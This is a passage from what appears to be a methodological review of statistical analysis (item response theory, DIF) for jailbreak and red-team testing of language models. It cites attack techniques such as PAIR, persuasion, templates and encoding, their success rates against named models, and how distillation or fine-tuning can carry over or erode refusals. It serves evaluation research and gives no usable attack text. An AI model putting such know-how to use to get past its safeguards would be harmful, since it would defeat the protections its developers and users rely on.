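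Models respond differently to the same system prompt, so using one prompt for every family doesn't remove the problem. Under the first attack, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had success rates of 88% and 90% by default. With a prompt describing an extraverted personality, the rates were 80% and 38%. A tester who used only that prompt would report a gap of 1.9 logits between the two models, even though their default rates are nearly identical.

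Direct requests, sent without an attack, had a 0% success rate in every condition, so an analyst who used them as the anchor would find no sign that the system prompt mattered. The personality descriptions are only a small sample of the instructions that models receive in practice. Fifteen role prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor, changed one attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B by −10 to +50 percentage points.

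All of these models are small and old by current standards, and each rate comes from only 50 requests, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models. The analyst can check whether a flagged weakness depends on the system prompt by repeating the comparison with no system prompt and with several ordinary ones. If the weakness appears in only one of these settings, the report should describe it as a finding about that combination of model, attack and setting.

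### Requests that are not really harmful

A model can appear to have a specific weakness because some of the base requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Even without an attack, models had answered between 31% and 52% of them, and more than 80% in some harm categories. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps.

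Chu and colleagues reported jailbreak success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category for political activities, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one request would clearly violate the policy and answering two others clearly would not. The remaining seven were borderline, often because they asked whether a model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do it.

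Harmless requests mislabeled as harmful raise the measured safety of a cautious model family that refuses them and lower that of a helpful family that answers them. Suppose 40% of the requests in a category are mislabeled this way, and two families both respond safely to 80% of the truly harmful ones. If one family refuses half of the harmless requests and the other answers them all, their recorded rates of safe responses are 68% and 48%, a false gap of 0.8 logits.

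Harmless requests can create a false weakness to an attack category if the categories use different base requests. If the tester applies every attack to every request, harmless requests are equally common in each category and are much less likely to make one category look like a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is comparing raw success rates across harm categories when some contain much harder requests than others. DIF analysis avoids this mistake by giving each item its own difficulty.

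Before the DIF analysis, several people can independently judge whether a full answer to each base request would break a written rule. The analyst can then run the analysis with and without the requests they disagree on. If a family's shift appears only on those requests, it probably reflects a different policy about what to answer.

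## What can the pattern reveal about training data and fine-tuning?

If family B's weakness to encoding remains after all of those checks, DIF alone can't identify its cause. Families A and B may differ at once in pretraining data, architecture, safety training, any filters around the model, and the older models from which they descend. Any of these differences could be responsible for a shift of −1.2 logits.

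The pattern of shifts across items can narrow down the possible causes, because different causes should produce different patterns. To confirm a cause, someone has to change it and see whether the pattern changes too.

### What each explanation predicts

Each possible cause in the table predicts a different pattern. Wei and colleagues proposed the first two in 2023, and Galisai and colleagues summarize them as "mismatched generalization" and "competing objectives".

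| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Safety training missed a form of input | Weak on that form in every harm category, on old and new items alike |
| Helpfulness outweighs refusal | Weak to persuasion and role-play, even in plain English |
| Training on published attacks | Strong on published items, weaker on new items of equal difficulty |
| Shared base model or distillation | Similar shifts on individual items, even across developers |
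| Fine-tuning weakened refusals in general | A similar drop in logits on every item, so no DIF between versions |
| Fine-tuning weakened some refusals | Larger drops on some items, so DIF between versions |

Different causes can produce the same pattern. Family B would also be weak to every kind of encoded request if its models were better at decoding, so the analyst still needs the decoding tests. To detect training on published attacks, the analyst must know from other families how difficult the new items are. Otherwise, new items that are harder for every family would look like evidence of memorization.

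### Weaknesses that follow lineage

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten responses to each prompt. They measured how similarly two models represent text by checking whether both models placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. Among pairs of models with very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength against one model was always a good predictor of its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, as one would expect if some prompts work on almost every model.

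Angell and colleagues changed the similarity by distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In three experiments, the student and teacher came from different model families. The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and 5,120 of the student's own refusals, but none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong against the student worked better on the teacher.

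The teacher never changed, so the student's weaknesses had become a better guide to the teacher's. The student may have acquired the teacher's pattern of weaknesses. But distillation may also have made the student harder to jailbreak, in which case the few prompts that still worked on it would be ones that work on most models. Subtracting overall robustness and item difficulty from each model's results, then comparing what remains, would help separate these explanations. If the student acquired the teacher's pattern, a developer could import weaknesses from another company's model by training on that model's harmless outputs.

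Fine-tuned models also seem to keep weaknesses from the models they started from. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks developed on the publicly released model they came from than to jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. This agrees with the experiment on 150 small models, in which those from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts.

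An analyst should record each model's base model as well as its developer. If two companies fine-tune the same base model and both products are vulnerable to encoding attacks, grouping by developer will show two shifts, while grouping by base model will show one. The weakness may then come from the base model rather than from either company's fine-tuning.

### Changing the safety data

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* provides a closer look at the effect of training data, because it compares differently trained versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes three sets of safety data:

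- Version 1 used 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts and ordinary requests.
- Version 2 used 63,000 WildJailbreak examples with a different kind of response, in which the model first summarizes its intended answer and checks whether it is safe.
- Version 3 used the same kind of response and 80,000 examples, including attacks made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer.

The next table shows the share of safe responses to 313 harmful requests. The last column is the change in logits from version 2 to version 3, calculated after adding 0.5 to the counts of safe and unsafe responses.

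| Attack | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Change from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.4% | −0.5 |
| Rewriting, developed on GPT-4o mini (PAIR-GPT) | 60.4% | 69.0% | 86.6% | 93.9% | +0.9 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 72.2% | 80.2% | 93.9% | 97.4% | +0.9 |
| Fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 71.2% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.0 |
| Templates (GPTFuzzer) | 37.1% | 99.4% | 75.1% | 95.8% | +2.0 |
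| Hidden in another task (ReNeLLM) | 26.2% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 96.8% | +0.8 |
| Repeated refinement (TAP) | 26.5% | 47.9% | 78.9% | 90.1% | +0.9 |

Version 1 is 2.5 logits safer than the original against fictional scenes but only 0.4 logits safer against persuasion. A DIF analysis of the two models would show a difference of 2.0 logits between these attacks, more than three times the ETS threshold for large DIF. The models have the same architecture and pretraining, so safety training alone can produce a shift of this size.

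Version 2 is 1.3 logits safer than version 1 against persuasion but 3.7 logits less safe against templates, although the training data for both came from WildJailbreak. The difference may come from the new kind of response or from the smaller number of examples. Either way, an analyst who inferred from version 2's weakness to templates that its training data lacked the relevant attacks could easily be wrong.

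Version 3 added examples of rewriting, persuasion and template attacks. Resistance improved most against templates. The added data contained no examples of hidden tasks or TAP, yet resistance to them improved about as much as resistance to persuasion. Some of this carry-over isn't surprising, because TAP, like PAIR, refines a prompt through repeated queries. The final version also answered slightly more harmless requests than the original (94.5% compared with 92.9%), so it didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything.

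The comparison has some weaknesses. GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM and TAP adapt to the model under attack, so different versions received different prompts. Only the first four rows use fixed items. The judges also sometimes marked the new model's stock refusal as unsafe, which could create false DIF between versions. Many of the counts are small, and the margin of error on the +0.9 for persuasion is about ±0.8.

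Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much the variety of training attacks matters. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how words in a text influence one another. The defense rejected 96.4% of attacks when its harmful training examples were all plain requests, 96.6% when they also included two kinds of jailbreak, and 98.3% when they were all hand-written jailbreaks. These figures are averages over attacks, so they could hide weaknesses to particular ones.

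*TRIDENT* (2025) found that varied training attacks helped. Llama 3.1 8B was safest when trained on harmful requests disguised with a range of techniques, compared with training on the same requests reworded in the past tense or hidden in another task by ReNeLLM. Training also reduced the success of some techniques that were absent from the data but resembled those in it. A weakness to role-play may therefore mean that a model saw too few attacks similar to role-play, not necessarily that role-play itself was missing from the data.

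Pretraining data can make refusals more durable. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared models with different pretraining recipes before and after an intervention that weakened their refusals. Refusals generally held up best in models whose recipes combined several safety measures, such as rephrasing harmful text and adding examples of refusals. The study used only 50 harmful prompts per model, so it can't show whether the recipes also protected against different kinds of attack.

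### Refusals that depend on the target

Safety training may also have gaps that depend on the subject of a request. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse to write hate speech about some minorities more reliably than about others. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, covering 16 groups. Each prompt combines a hateful statement with a scenario and one of four attack techniques. Three language models judged the responses of 14 models by majority vote, and the vote matched human labels 90.5% of the time.

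In English, the largest models' safe-response rates were at least 15 percentage points above their own averages when the target was Black people, and 7 to 20 points below when the target was people with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues suggest that the models learned from data dominated by American public debate, which gives some groups more attention than others.

That explanation is plausible, but the study did not examine or change the models' original training data. Each group also had its own set of hateful statements, and some sets may be easier to recognize as hateful. The Portuguese results partly address this concern because the statements came from a different collection. Among the groups tested in both languages, the models again responded safely most often to statements about Black people and least often to statements about disabled people, although the differences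 were smaller.

Most of this pattern would not appear as DIF between model families. If every family is less safe on prompts that target disabled people, the item response model treats those prompts as more difficult. A DIF analysis can therefore miss even a serious gap in safety data if all developers share it.

Brito and colleagues also report that larger models protect the groups less equally. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, the average rate of safe responses rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation across groups rose about fifteenfold, from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. In logits, however, the standard deviation only roughly doubled, from 0.2 to 0.5. Much of the apparent change arises because an average of 2% leaves little room for groups to differ in percentage points.

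Brito and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer Gemini's refusals to its own harmful responses. They left one group or one attack technique out of the training data, then tested the model on the omitted group or technique.

| Left out of training | Safe before | Safe after | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans as the target | 32% | 73% | +1.7 |
| Logical rationalization, which presents hate speech as an analytical exercise | 6% | 39% | +2.3 |

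Training improved safety on both the technique and the group missing from the training data. The model remained unsafe on most prompts using the missing technique, logical rationalization, but on the logit scale it improved more on that technique than on the missing group. Like version 3's gains on attacks outside its training data, this is evidence against assuming that every weakness comes from a matching gap in the data. However, MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so the model may have learned to refuse more requests of every kind.

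### When fine-tuning erodes refusals

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a model on harmless questions, with answers written either by people or by the model itself. The human answers made the model much more harmful, while its own answers had little effect. Both procedures updated the model in the same way, so the damage seems to come mainly from learning new content.

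If fine-tuning damages safety uniformly, a DIF analysis comparing the model before and after should find lower robustness but no family shifts. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found something close to this after training models to comply with harmful requests from a single category. The models became harmful in nearly every category, with an average score of about 4.6 out of 5, and were only slightly worse in the category used for training. The model trained on privacy requests was the main exception. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for categories to differ, so a milder version of the training would be a better test.

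*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, raised attack success rates least in harm categories where they had started at 0%. The paper suggests that WildGuard's original training covered those categories better.

A uniform drop in safety could produce the same result. If safety falls by one logit in every category, a category with 99% safe responses falls to 97.3%, while one with 80% falls to 60%. Rates such as 6.2% and 10.0% suggest that some categories had only 10 to 16 prompts, too few to detect a fall from 99% to 97.3%. The analyst would need more prompts and a comparison in logits to call this damage selective.

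Different kinds of fine-tuning can also produce the same failure rate. Kabir and Tiganj made one copy of Qwen2.5 7B harmful with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful responses, and another by training it to imitate examples. Their harmfulness scores were 5.0 and 4.8. Adding an instruction to consider safety before answering lowered the scores to 1.0 and 4.1. A test with only direct requests would not have shown this difference.

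In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same instruction reduced scores from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after imitation. The difference between the two kinds of training seen in Qwen did not appear in Llama. An analyst therefore can't assume that a pattern linked to one kind of training in one model family will identify that training in another.

### Finding groups from the responses

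Developer names may be the wrong way to group models, especially if the weakness follows a base model or dataset that nobody has disclosed. A mixture model instead assumes that the models belong to a few unknown classes and estimates each model's chance of belonging to each one. Wallin and Huang give the formula

τ_g = π_g L_g / Σ π_h L_h.

Here π_g is the share of all models in class g, and L_g is the probability of this model's responses if it belongs to that class. The sum in the denominator covers all classes.

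Suppose half of all models have no encoding weakness and the other half have a shift of −1.2. A model with θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of responding safely to an encoding item with a difficulty of 0.5 if it lacks the weakness and a 23% chance if it has the weakness. If the model is unsafe on 7 of 10 such items, the probability that it has the weakness rises only from 50% to 67%, because seven failures are not unusual for a model without it.

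Wallin and Huang recommend keeping each model's class probabilities, because assigning it to its most likely class discards the uncertainty. They also advise fitting the statistical model from several starting points, since different starting points can produce different classes. The classes may differ only in overall robustness, with no DIF. If the anchor items are also unknown, the choice of anchors affects the classes, which in turn affect which items show DIF.

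Some judges grade responses on a scale from refusal to full compliance. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) extends the approach to such ordered ratings. In its model, each class has its own trait average, trait spread and DIF effects.

A latent space model replaces classes with a map. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used the equation

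logit P(correct) = θ + β − d,

where β is the item's easiness and d is the distance between the model and the item on the map. The fitting procedure estimates all the positions from the responses. In a jailbreak test, a model at a distance of 1 from the role-play items and 3 from the encoding items would be two logits less safe on encoding items than on role-play items of equal easiness. Models with similar weaknesses would tend to appear near each other, whoever developed them.

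Luo and colleagues applied the method to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Questions often grouped by their correct answer rather than by the reasoning they required. On one set of 250 yes-or-no questions, a model called BgGPT was right on all 122 where the answer was "yes" and wrong on all 128 where it was "no". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. The difference the map found between the models was real but had little to do with reasoning.

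A map of jailbreak responses could separate models by the wording of their refusals if the judge misread some phrases. The analyst should therefore compare the groups with information the fitting procedure did not use, such as base model, release date and known training data. If Llama descendants from five companies fall in the same group, shared lineage is a good hypothesis, but it would still need an experiment because those companies may also have used the same public safety data.

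### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct experiment is to start with one base model and change only its training data. A researcher could use this to test whether a lack of encoded examples in training makes a model vulnerable to encoded jailbreaks.

1. Test the base model on items with known difficulty and discrimination.
2. Train a control version on refusals of plain harmful requests.
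3. Train a second version on the same number of refusals of the same requests, but with some requests encoded.
4. Test both versions on the original items and on new encoding items of equal difficulty, with the same judge and settings.
5. Repeat the training several times and look for DIF between the versions.

In this invented example, the numbers are average logits of a safe response.

| Items | Base model | Control version | Version with encoded examples |
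|---|---|---|---|
| Other attacks | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Published encoding items | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| New encoding items | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The control version improves by 0.4 logits on all items, so it shows no DIF relative to the base model. The version with encoded examples improves by 0.5 logits on other attacks, 1.5 on published encoding items and 0.8 on new ones. Its gain specific to encoding is therefore 1.0 logits on published items but only 0.3 on new ones, which suggests that most of the gain comes from familiarity with the published attacks. If all items have the same discrimination, these comparisons don't depend on the choice of anchor.

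Step 5 requires repeated training because thousands of responses from one trained model still provide evidence about only one training run. Suppose the specific gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. With five runs per version, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/5) = 0.25 logits, however many prompts the researcher uses. The specific gain of 0.3 on new items could not then be distinguished from zero.

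A clear result would show that adding encoded examples makes this base model more resistant to encoded attacks. Family B may have a different architecture and different safety training, so the result would not show that a lack of such examples caused its weakness. B's developer could repeat the experiment on its own model. Even if that fixed the weakness, a lack of encoded examples might not have caused it, because training on some attacks can improve resistance to others.

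## What would a calibrated set of red-team items need?

The training experiment with encoded examples starts from items of known difficulty and discrimination. Estimating those values requires responses from many models, but public jailbreak data usually include many items and few models.

### Attacks without a fixed text

An item is a base request with a fixed attack applied to it, but many strong attacks have no fixed text. In PAIR, for example, a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's reply, so each target receives different prompts.

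A tester can freeze such an attack by running it once, saving the prompt and sending the same text to every model. A frozen prompt measures resistance to that text, which is roughly the risk from someone who copies a published jailbreak. Frozen prompts suit item response theory because every model faces the same item. However, developers can train on the text, and it may work unusually well on the model family the tester used to develop it. Multi-turn attacks are also awkward to freeze, since a saved third message may make no sense if the model's second reply is different.

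Alternatively, the tester can fix the procedure and let the prompt text vary. Each item then consists of a base request, an attacking program, the model that writes the prompts, the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the judge the program uses to detect success. A safe result means that this attacker failed within the allowed attempts. This reflects the risk from a persistent attacker more closely than a fixed prompt does, but the result depends partly on luck and on the attacking model, which may be better at jailbreaking models related to it.

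Two tests can therefore differ even when they use the same requests. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a public data set, contains the responses of 81 models to 400 HarmBench requests sent directly. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to its requests and used a different judge. A robustness estimate from the direct version could poorly predict results on the original.

A red-team set should include both frozen prompts and procedures, but each bundle should contain only one kind. If all the role-play items are frozen prompts and all the persuasion items are procedures, a difference between the two categories may come from the kind of item. Frozen prompts are cheaper and make results easier to compare over time. Procedures are necessary for testing the most robust models, which frozen prompts rarely break.

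### How many models does one item need?

Suppose an analyst tests n unrelated models from each of two families, sends each model one item once, and already knows how robust the models are. If every model has a chance p of responding safely, the standard error of the family shift is

√(2 / (n p(1 − p))).

With 20 models per family and even odds, this is √(8/20) = 0.63 logits.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% level, the analyst needs a standard error no larger than the shift divided by 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% chance. For a shift of 0.64 logits, the ETS limit for large DIF, the standard error can be at most about 0.23. That takes about 150 models per family if safe and unsafe responses are equally likely, and many more if most responses are safe.

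| Chance of a safe response | Standard error with 20 models per family | Models per family needed to detect 0.64 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | about 150 |
| 80% | 0.79 | about 240 |
| 95% | 1.45 | about 800 |

With 20 models per family and even odds, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.64 logits is only 17%. An estimate must exceed 1.24 logits to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction will be about twice the true shift or larger. If the analyst tests 200 items with a Bonferroni correction, they need about 400 models per family at even odds, up from about 150.

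No developer has released that many models. Alibaba has the most in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with 36 of the 192, followed by Mistral AI with 19, OpenAI with 17 and Google with 16. Anthropic has six and xAI three. A large reference group helps only a little, because nearly all of the standard error comes from the smaller group. Comparing Anthropic's six models with the other 186 gives a standard error of 0.83 logits at even odds, so the analyst could reliably detect only shifts of about 2.3 logits or more.

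Public jailbreak data can be even thinner. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* has 2,001 items covering five jailbreak methods, but only 10 models. Suppose five models belonged to one family, and all five failed an item that the other five resisted. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the results, would give p = 2/252 = 0.008. That is the strongest evidence a single item could provide with ten models, but a Bonferroni correction for 2,001 items requires a p-value below 0.000025, so an item-by-item analysis with this correction could never flag anything.

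Exact tests are still useful at this size because the usual approximations can fail when a table has empty cells. In simulations, *Using Exact Tests from Algebraic Statistics in Sparse Multi-way Analyses* (2023) found that exact DIF tests kept false alarms at the intended rate and had substantial power in small samples where the ordinary estimates rarely existed.

Other collections also have few responses per item. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 8.4 million items and 92.1 million responses, an average of about 11 per item.

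### What bundles gain

If all responses were independent, 20 models per family would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.64 across a bundle of eight items, instead of the 150 that one item needs.

Responses are rarely that independent. Models from one family may differ in how they handle an attack category, and a family's shift may vary between items in the category. If n is the number of models per family and m the number of items, the standard error for the category at even odds is approximately

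√(8/(nm) + 2s²/n + t²/m).

The first term is the chance variation in individual responses. In the second term, s is the standard deviation of vulnerability to the category among models of the same family. In the third term, t is the standard deviation of the family shift across items. The third term matters only when generalizing to untested attacks.

The table uses invented values of s = 0.5 and t = 0.6. The figures in parentheses include only the luck in individual responses.

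| Models per family | 10 items | 40 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 (0.40) | 0.39 (0.20) | 0.35 (0.13) |
| 20 | 0.32 (0.20) | 0.21 (0.10) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| 100 | 0.22 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.03) |

With five models per family, increasing the number of items from 40 to 100 barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.32 with unlimited items. An analyst who treated every response as independent would report a standard error of 0.13 for 100 items instead of the correct 0.35, and would mistake many differences between individual models for shifts between families.

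The gain shrinks further when items share a template. Suppose 40 encoding items come from four templates, with ten base requests each, and a family's shift varies between templates but not within them. The third term is then t²/4 instead of t²/40. With 20 models per family, the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.35, which is larger than the 0.32 from ten items that each use a different template.

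Related models have the same effect. If each family's 20 models are four releases, each in five nearly identical versions, the second term becomes 2s²/4. With 40 independent items, the standard error is 0.38, about the same as with five unrelated models. Model catalogs can also list the same model twice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two entries that apparently served the same model. The entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of responses, less often than they disagreed with their own earlier responses (10.0% to 10.2%).

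Repeated sampling reduces only the error due to chance in individual responses. With 20 models per family and 40 items, taking ten responses per item instead of one lowers the standard error from 0.21 to 0.19. Doubling the number of models instead lowers it to 0.16 with a fifth as many responses. Repeated sampling helps more when models are very robust. If 99% of responses are safe, taking ten responses per item lowers the standard error from 0.54 to 0.24, because failures are so rare that chance causes most of the error.

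Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between querying a model again and adding an independent one. In their simulations, errors in the item parameter estimates fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Errors in the ability estimates fell at the same rate with the number of items. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that more items improved estimates of ability but did little to improve those of difficulty and discrimination.

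### Calibrating items with few models

Calibration can fail completely when the number of models is small. An item's estimated difficulty may go to infinity if almost every model fails it, and its estimated discrimination may do the same if it perfectly separates the more robust models from the less robust ones. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) found that standard item response theory gave unusable estimates of both parameters for 100 mathematics questions answered by 50 models. Its own method did better by also using the length of each model's reasoning, but nobody knows whether reasoning length would be as informative about refusals.

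A prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data, keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and calibrated the items separately in each. They chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

| | Without priors | With priors |
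|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was luck, even with nearly a hundred models in each half. Priors clearly help, but the test probably overstates how well both methods work. A random split puts Qwen models in both halves, so an item that separates Qwen from everyone else would discriminate in both. A stricter test is to leave out one model family at a time, calibrate on the rest and see how well the results predict the missing family. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) did this for capability tests.

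The choice of software also matters. Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Classical methods could be infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites the same research as finding that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and follows its advice to check an analysis by simulation. For jailbreaks, the analyst could simulate responses from the fitted model with a shift of −0.64 added to one family's encoding items, and repeat the simulation and the whole analysis a few hundred times. The share of runs that find the shift is the power of the planned test. The same simulation with no shift gives the false alarm rate. Both estimates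 are more reliable than the formulas above because they include the errors in robustness, difficulty and anchors.

Repeated responses can also enter the calibration directly. If a model is safe on 7 of 10 attempts, reducing this to a single 1 throws information away. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model keeps it by choosing the parameters that minimize

Σ[W ln(1 + e^η) − Yη],

where W is the number of responses to an item from one model, Y is the number of correct ones (here, safe ones) and η is the predicted logit. Y can also include probabilities, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice test. Jailbreak testers usually can't observe the probability of a safe response, but they can estimate it from repeated samples.

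In the simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding right-or-wrong answers to a sample of probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. The two kinds of data must also measure the same thing. When Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same models tended to get higher ability estimates on one than the other. A red-team set that mixed single attempts from one laboratory with ten-sample averages from another could have both problems.

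When they plotted each model's average probability of a correct answer on MMLU against its estimated ability, models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch. After they weighted the questions by discrimination, the branches nearly merged. They explain that the way the method estimates ability makes the weighted average match the prediction, so the merging is not evidence that the families no longer differ. An analyst who plots only discrimination-weighted scores could therefore miss a family pattern in the raw responses that may indicate DIF.

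### Why a short test for ranking can miss a weak category

Once item parameters are known, a tester can rank models using far fewer items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. Their adaptive test estimates a model's robustness, sends the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. An item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the probability that the model resists it. The test therefore tends to select items with high discrimination that the model has a roughly even chance of resisting.

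The short test was judged by how well it ranked ten models left out of the calibration. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
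| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On a sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while about 556 random items were enough to reach it. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed tests, which give every model the same items. One version reached 0.90 with savings of 80% to 99.8% across the benchmarks where item selection helped.

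Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report similar savings on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, where ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

These savings help someone who wants a ranking, but a six-item test can't include even two items from each of four attack categories. The selection rule makes this worse. Suppose again that role-play items have a discrimination of 2 and encoding items 0.5. When each attack has an even chance of succeeding, a role-play item gives 2² / 0.5² = 16 times as much information about general robustness. An adaptive test would use up its well-matched role-play items before using any encoding items, and could rank models very well without ever finding family B's weakness.

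If the test started with encoding items, family B's failures would lower its estimated robustness. The program would then choose easier items, and family B would look weak overall to the tester. Adaptive tests also give different items to different models, which leaves fewer comparisons between families on the same item.

A DIF analysis may need items that add nothing to a ranking. If the first ten encoding items already put the models in order, a fortieth is redundant for ranking, but it makes the estimate of the category's shift more precise.

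A tester can adapt the selection rule to diagnosis. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed tests draws items in turn from four difficulty bands. A diagnostic test could draw in turn from the attack categories, each time using the item that most reduces the standard error of that category's shift. It would need more items than a ranking test, and the tester should judge it by whether it reproduces the shifts estimated from the full set.

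### Crossing requests with attacks

In a crossed design, the tester applies every attack to every base request and sends every resulting item to every model. If model family B is unusually weak on fraud requests, that weakness then affects all attack categories, so the tester won't mistake it for a weakness to encoding attacks.

Without crossing, the effects of two factors are hard to separate, as Bulut's study of coding agents shows. Each agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. On a public leaderboard with 166 runs, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the models and 38% to the scaffolds. But most runs were the only evidence about both their model and their scaffold, so the split depended largely on the statistical assumptions. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds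 were crossed, models accounted for 81% of the variation and scaffolds for 14%.

Predicting results for untested combinations of jailbreak template and request works only if the effects specific to each combination are small. In Bulut's simulations, predicted abilities for untested combinations correlated at 0.91 with the true values when the standard deviation of these effects was 0.3 logits, but at only 0.58 when it was 1.0. Small models trained on the same data already differ in which combinations they fail on, so a red-teamer shouldn't expect such predictions to be accurate.

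An example set might have six attack categories, eight independently written techniques in each category, and 20 base requests. Crossing every technique with every request gives 960 items. With four families of ten models each, one response per model to each item makes 38,400 responses. If techniques rather than items are treated as the independent units, the earlier values of s and t give a standard error of about 0.32 logits for one family's shift on one category relative to another family. The table shows what would reduce this error.

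| Change to the design | Standard error | Shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 40 base requests instead of 20 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 16 techniques per category instead of 8 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 20 models per family instead of 10 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 16 techniques and 20 models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The original design would detect family B's encoding shift of −1.2 about 97% of the time. It would often miss a shift of 0.64, and doubling the number of base requests would barely help. A tester with extra money would do better to commission new techniques and add unrelated models.

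### Anchors, difficulty and judges

These figures assume that the difference in overall robustness is known. If the analyst estimates it from the other five categories, and none of them has a shift, the standard error rises from 0.32 to about 0.35. The analyst should choose the anchor items and record the reason before seeing the results, then check whether the shifts hold with other anchors.

Each category needs items across the whole range of difficulty. An item two logits easier or harder than a model's robustness gives about 42% as much information as a matched item, and one three logits away gives about 18%. If all the encoding items were easy and all the multi-turn items hard, robust models would provide little information about encoding and weak models little about multi-turn attacks. A difference between the categories could then come from which models provided the information.

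To measure robust models, a calibrated set needs hard items above all. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied were safe more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this range as extra resolution, but a model that is safe on 99.9% of 1,000 items has failed only once, so one more failure would noticeably change its estimated robustness.

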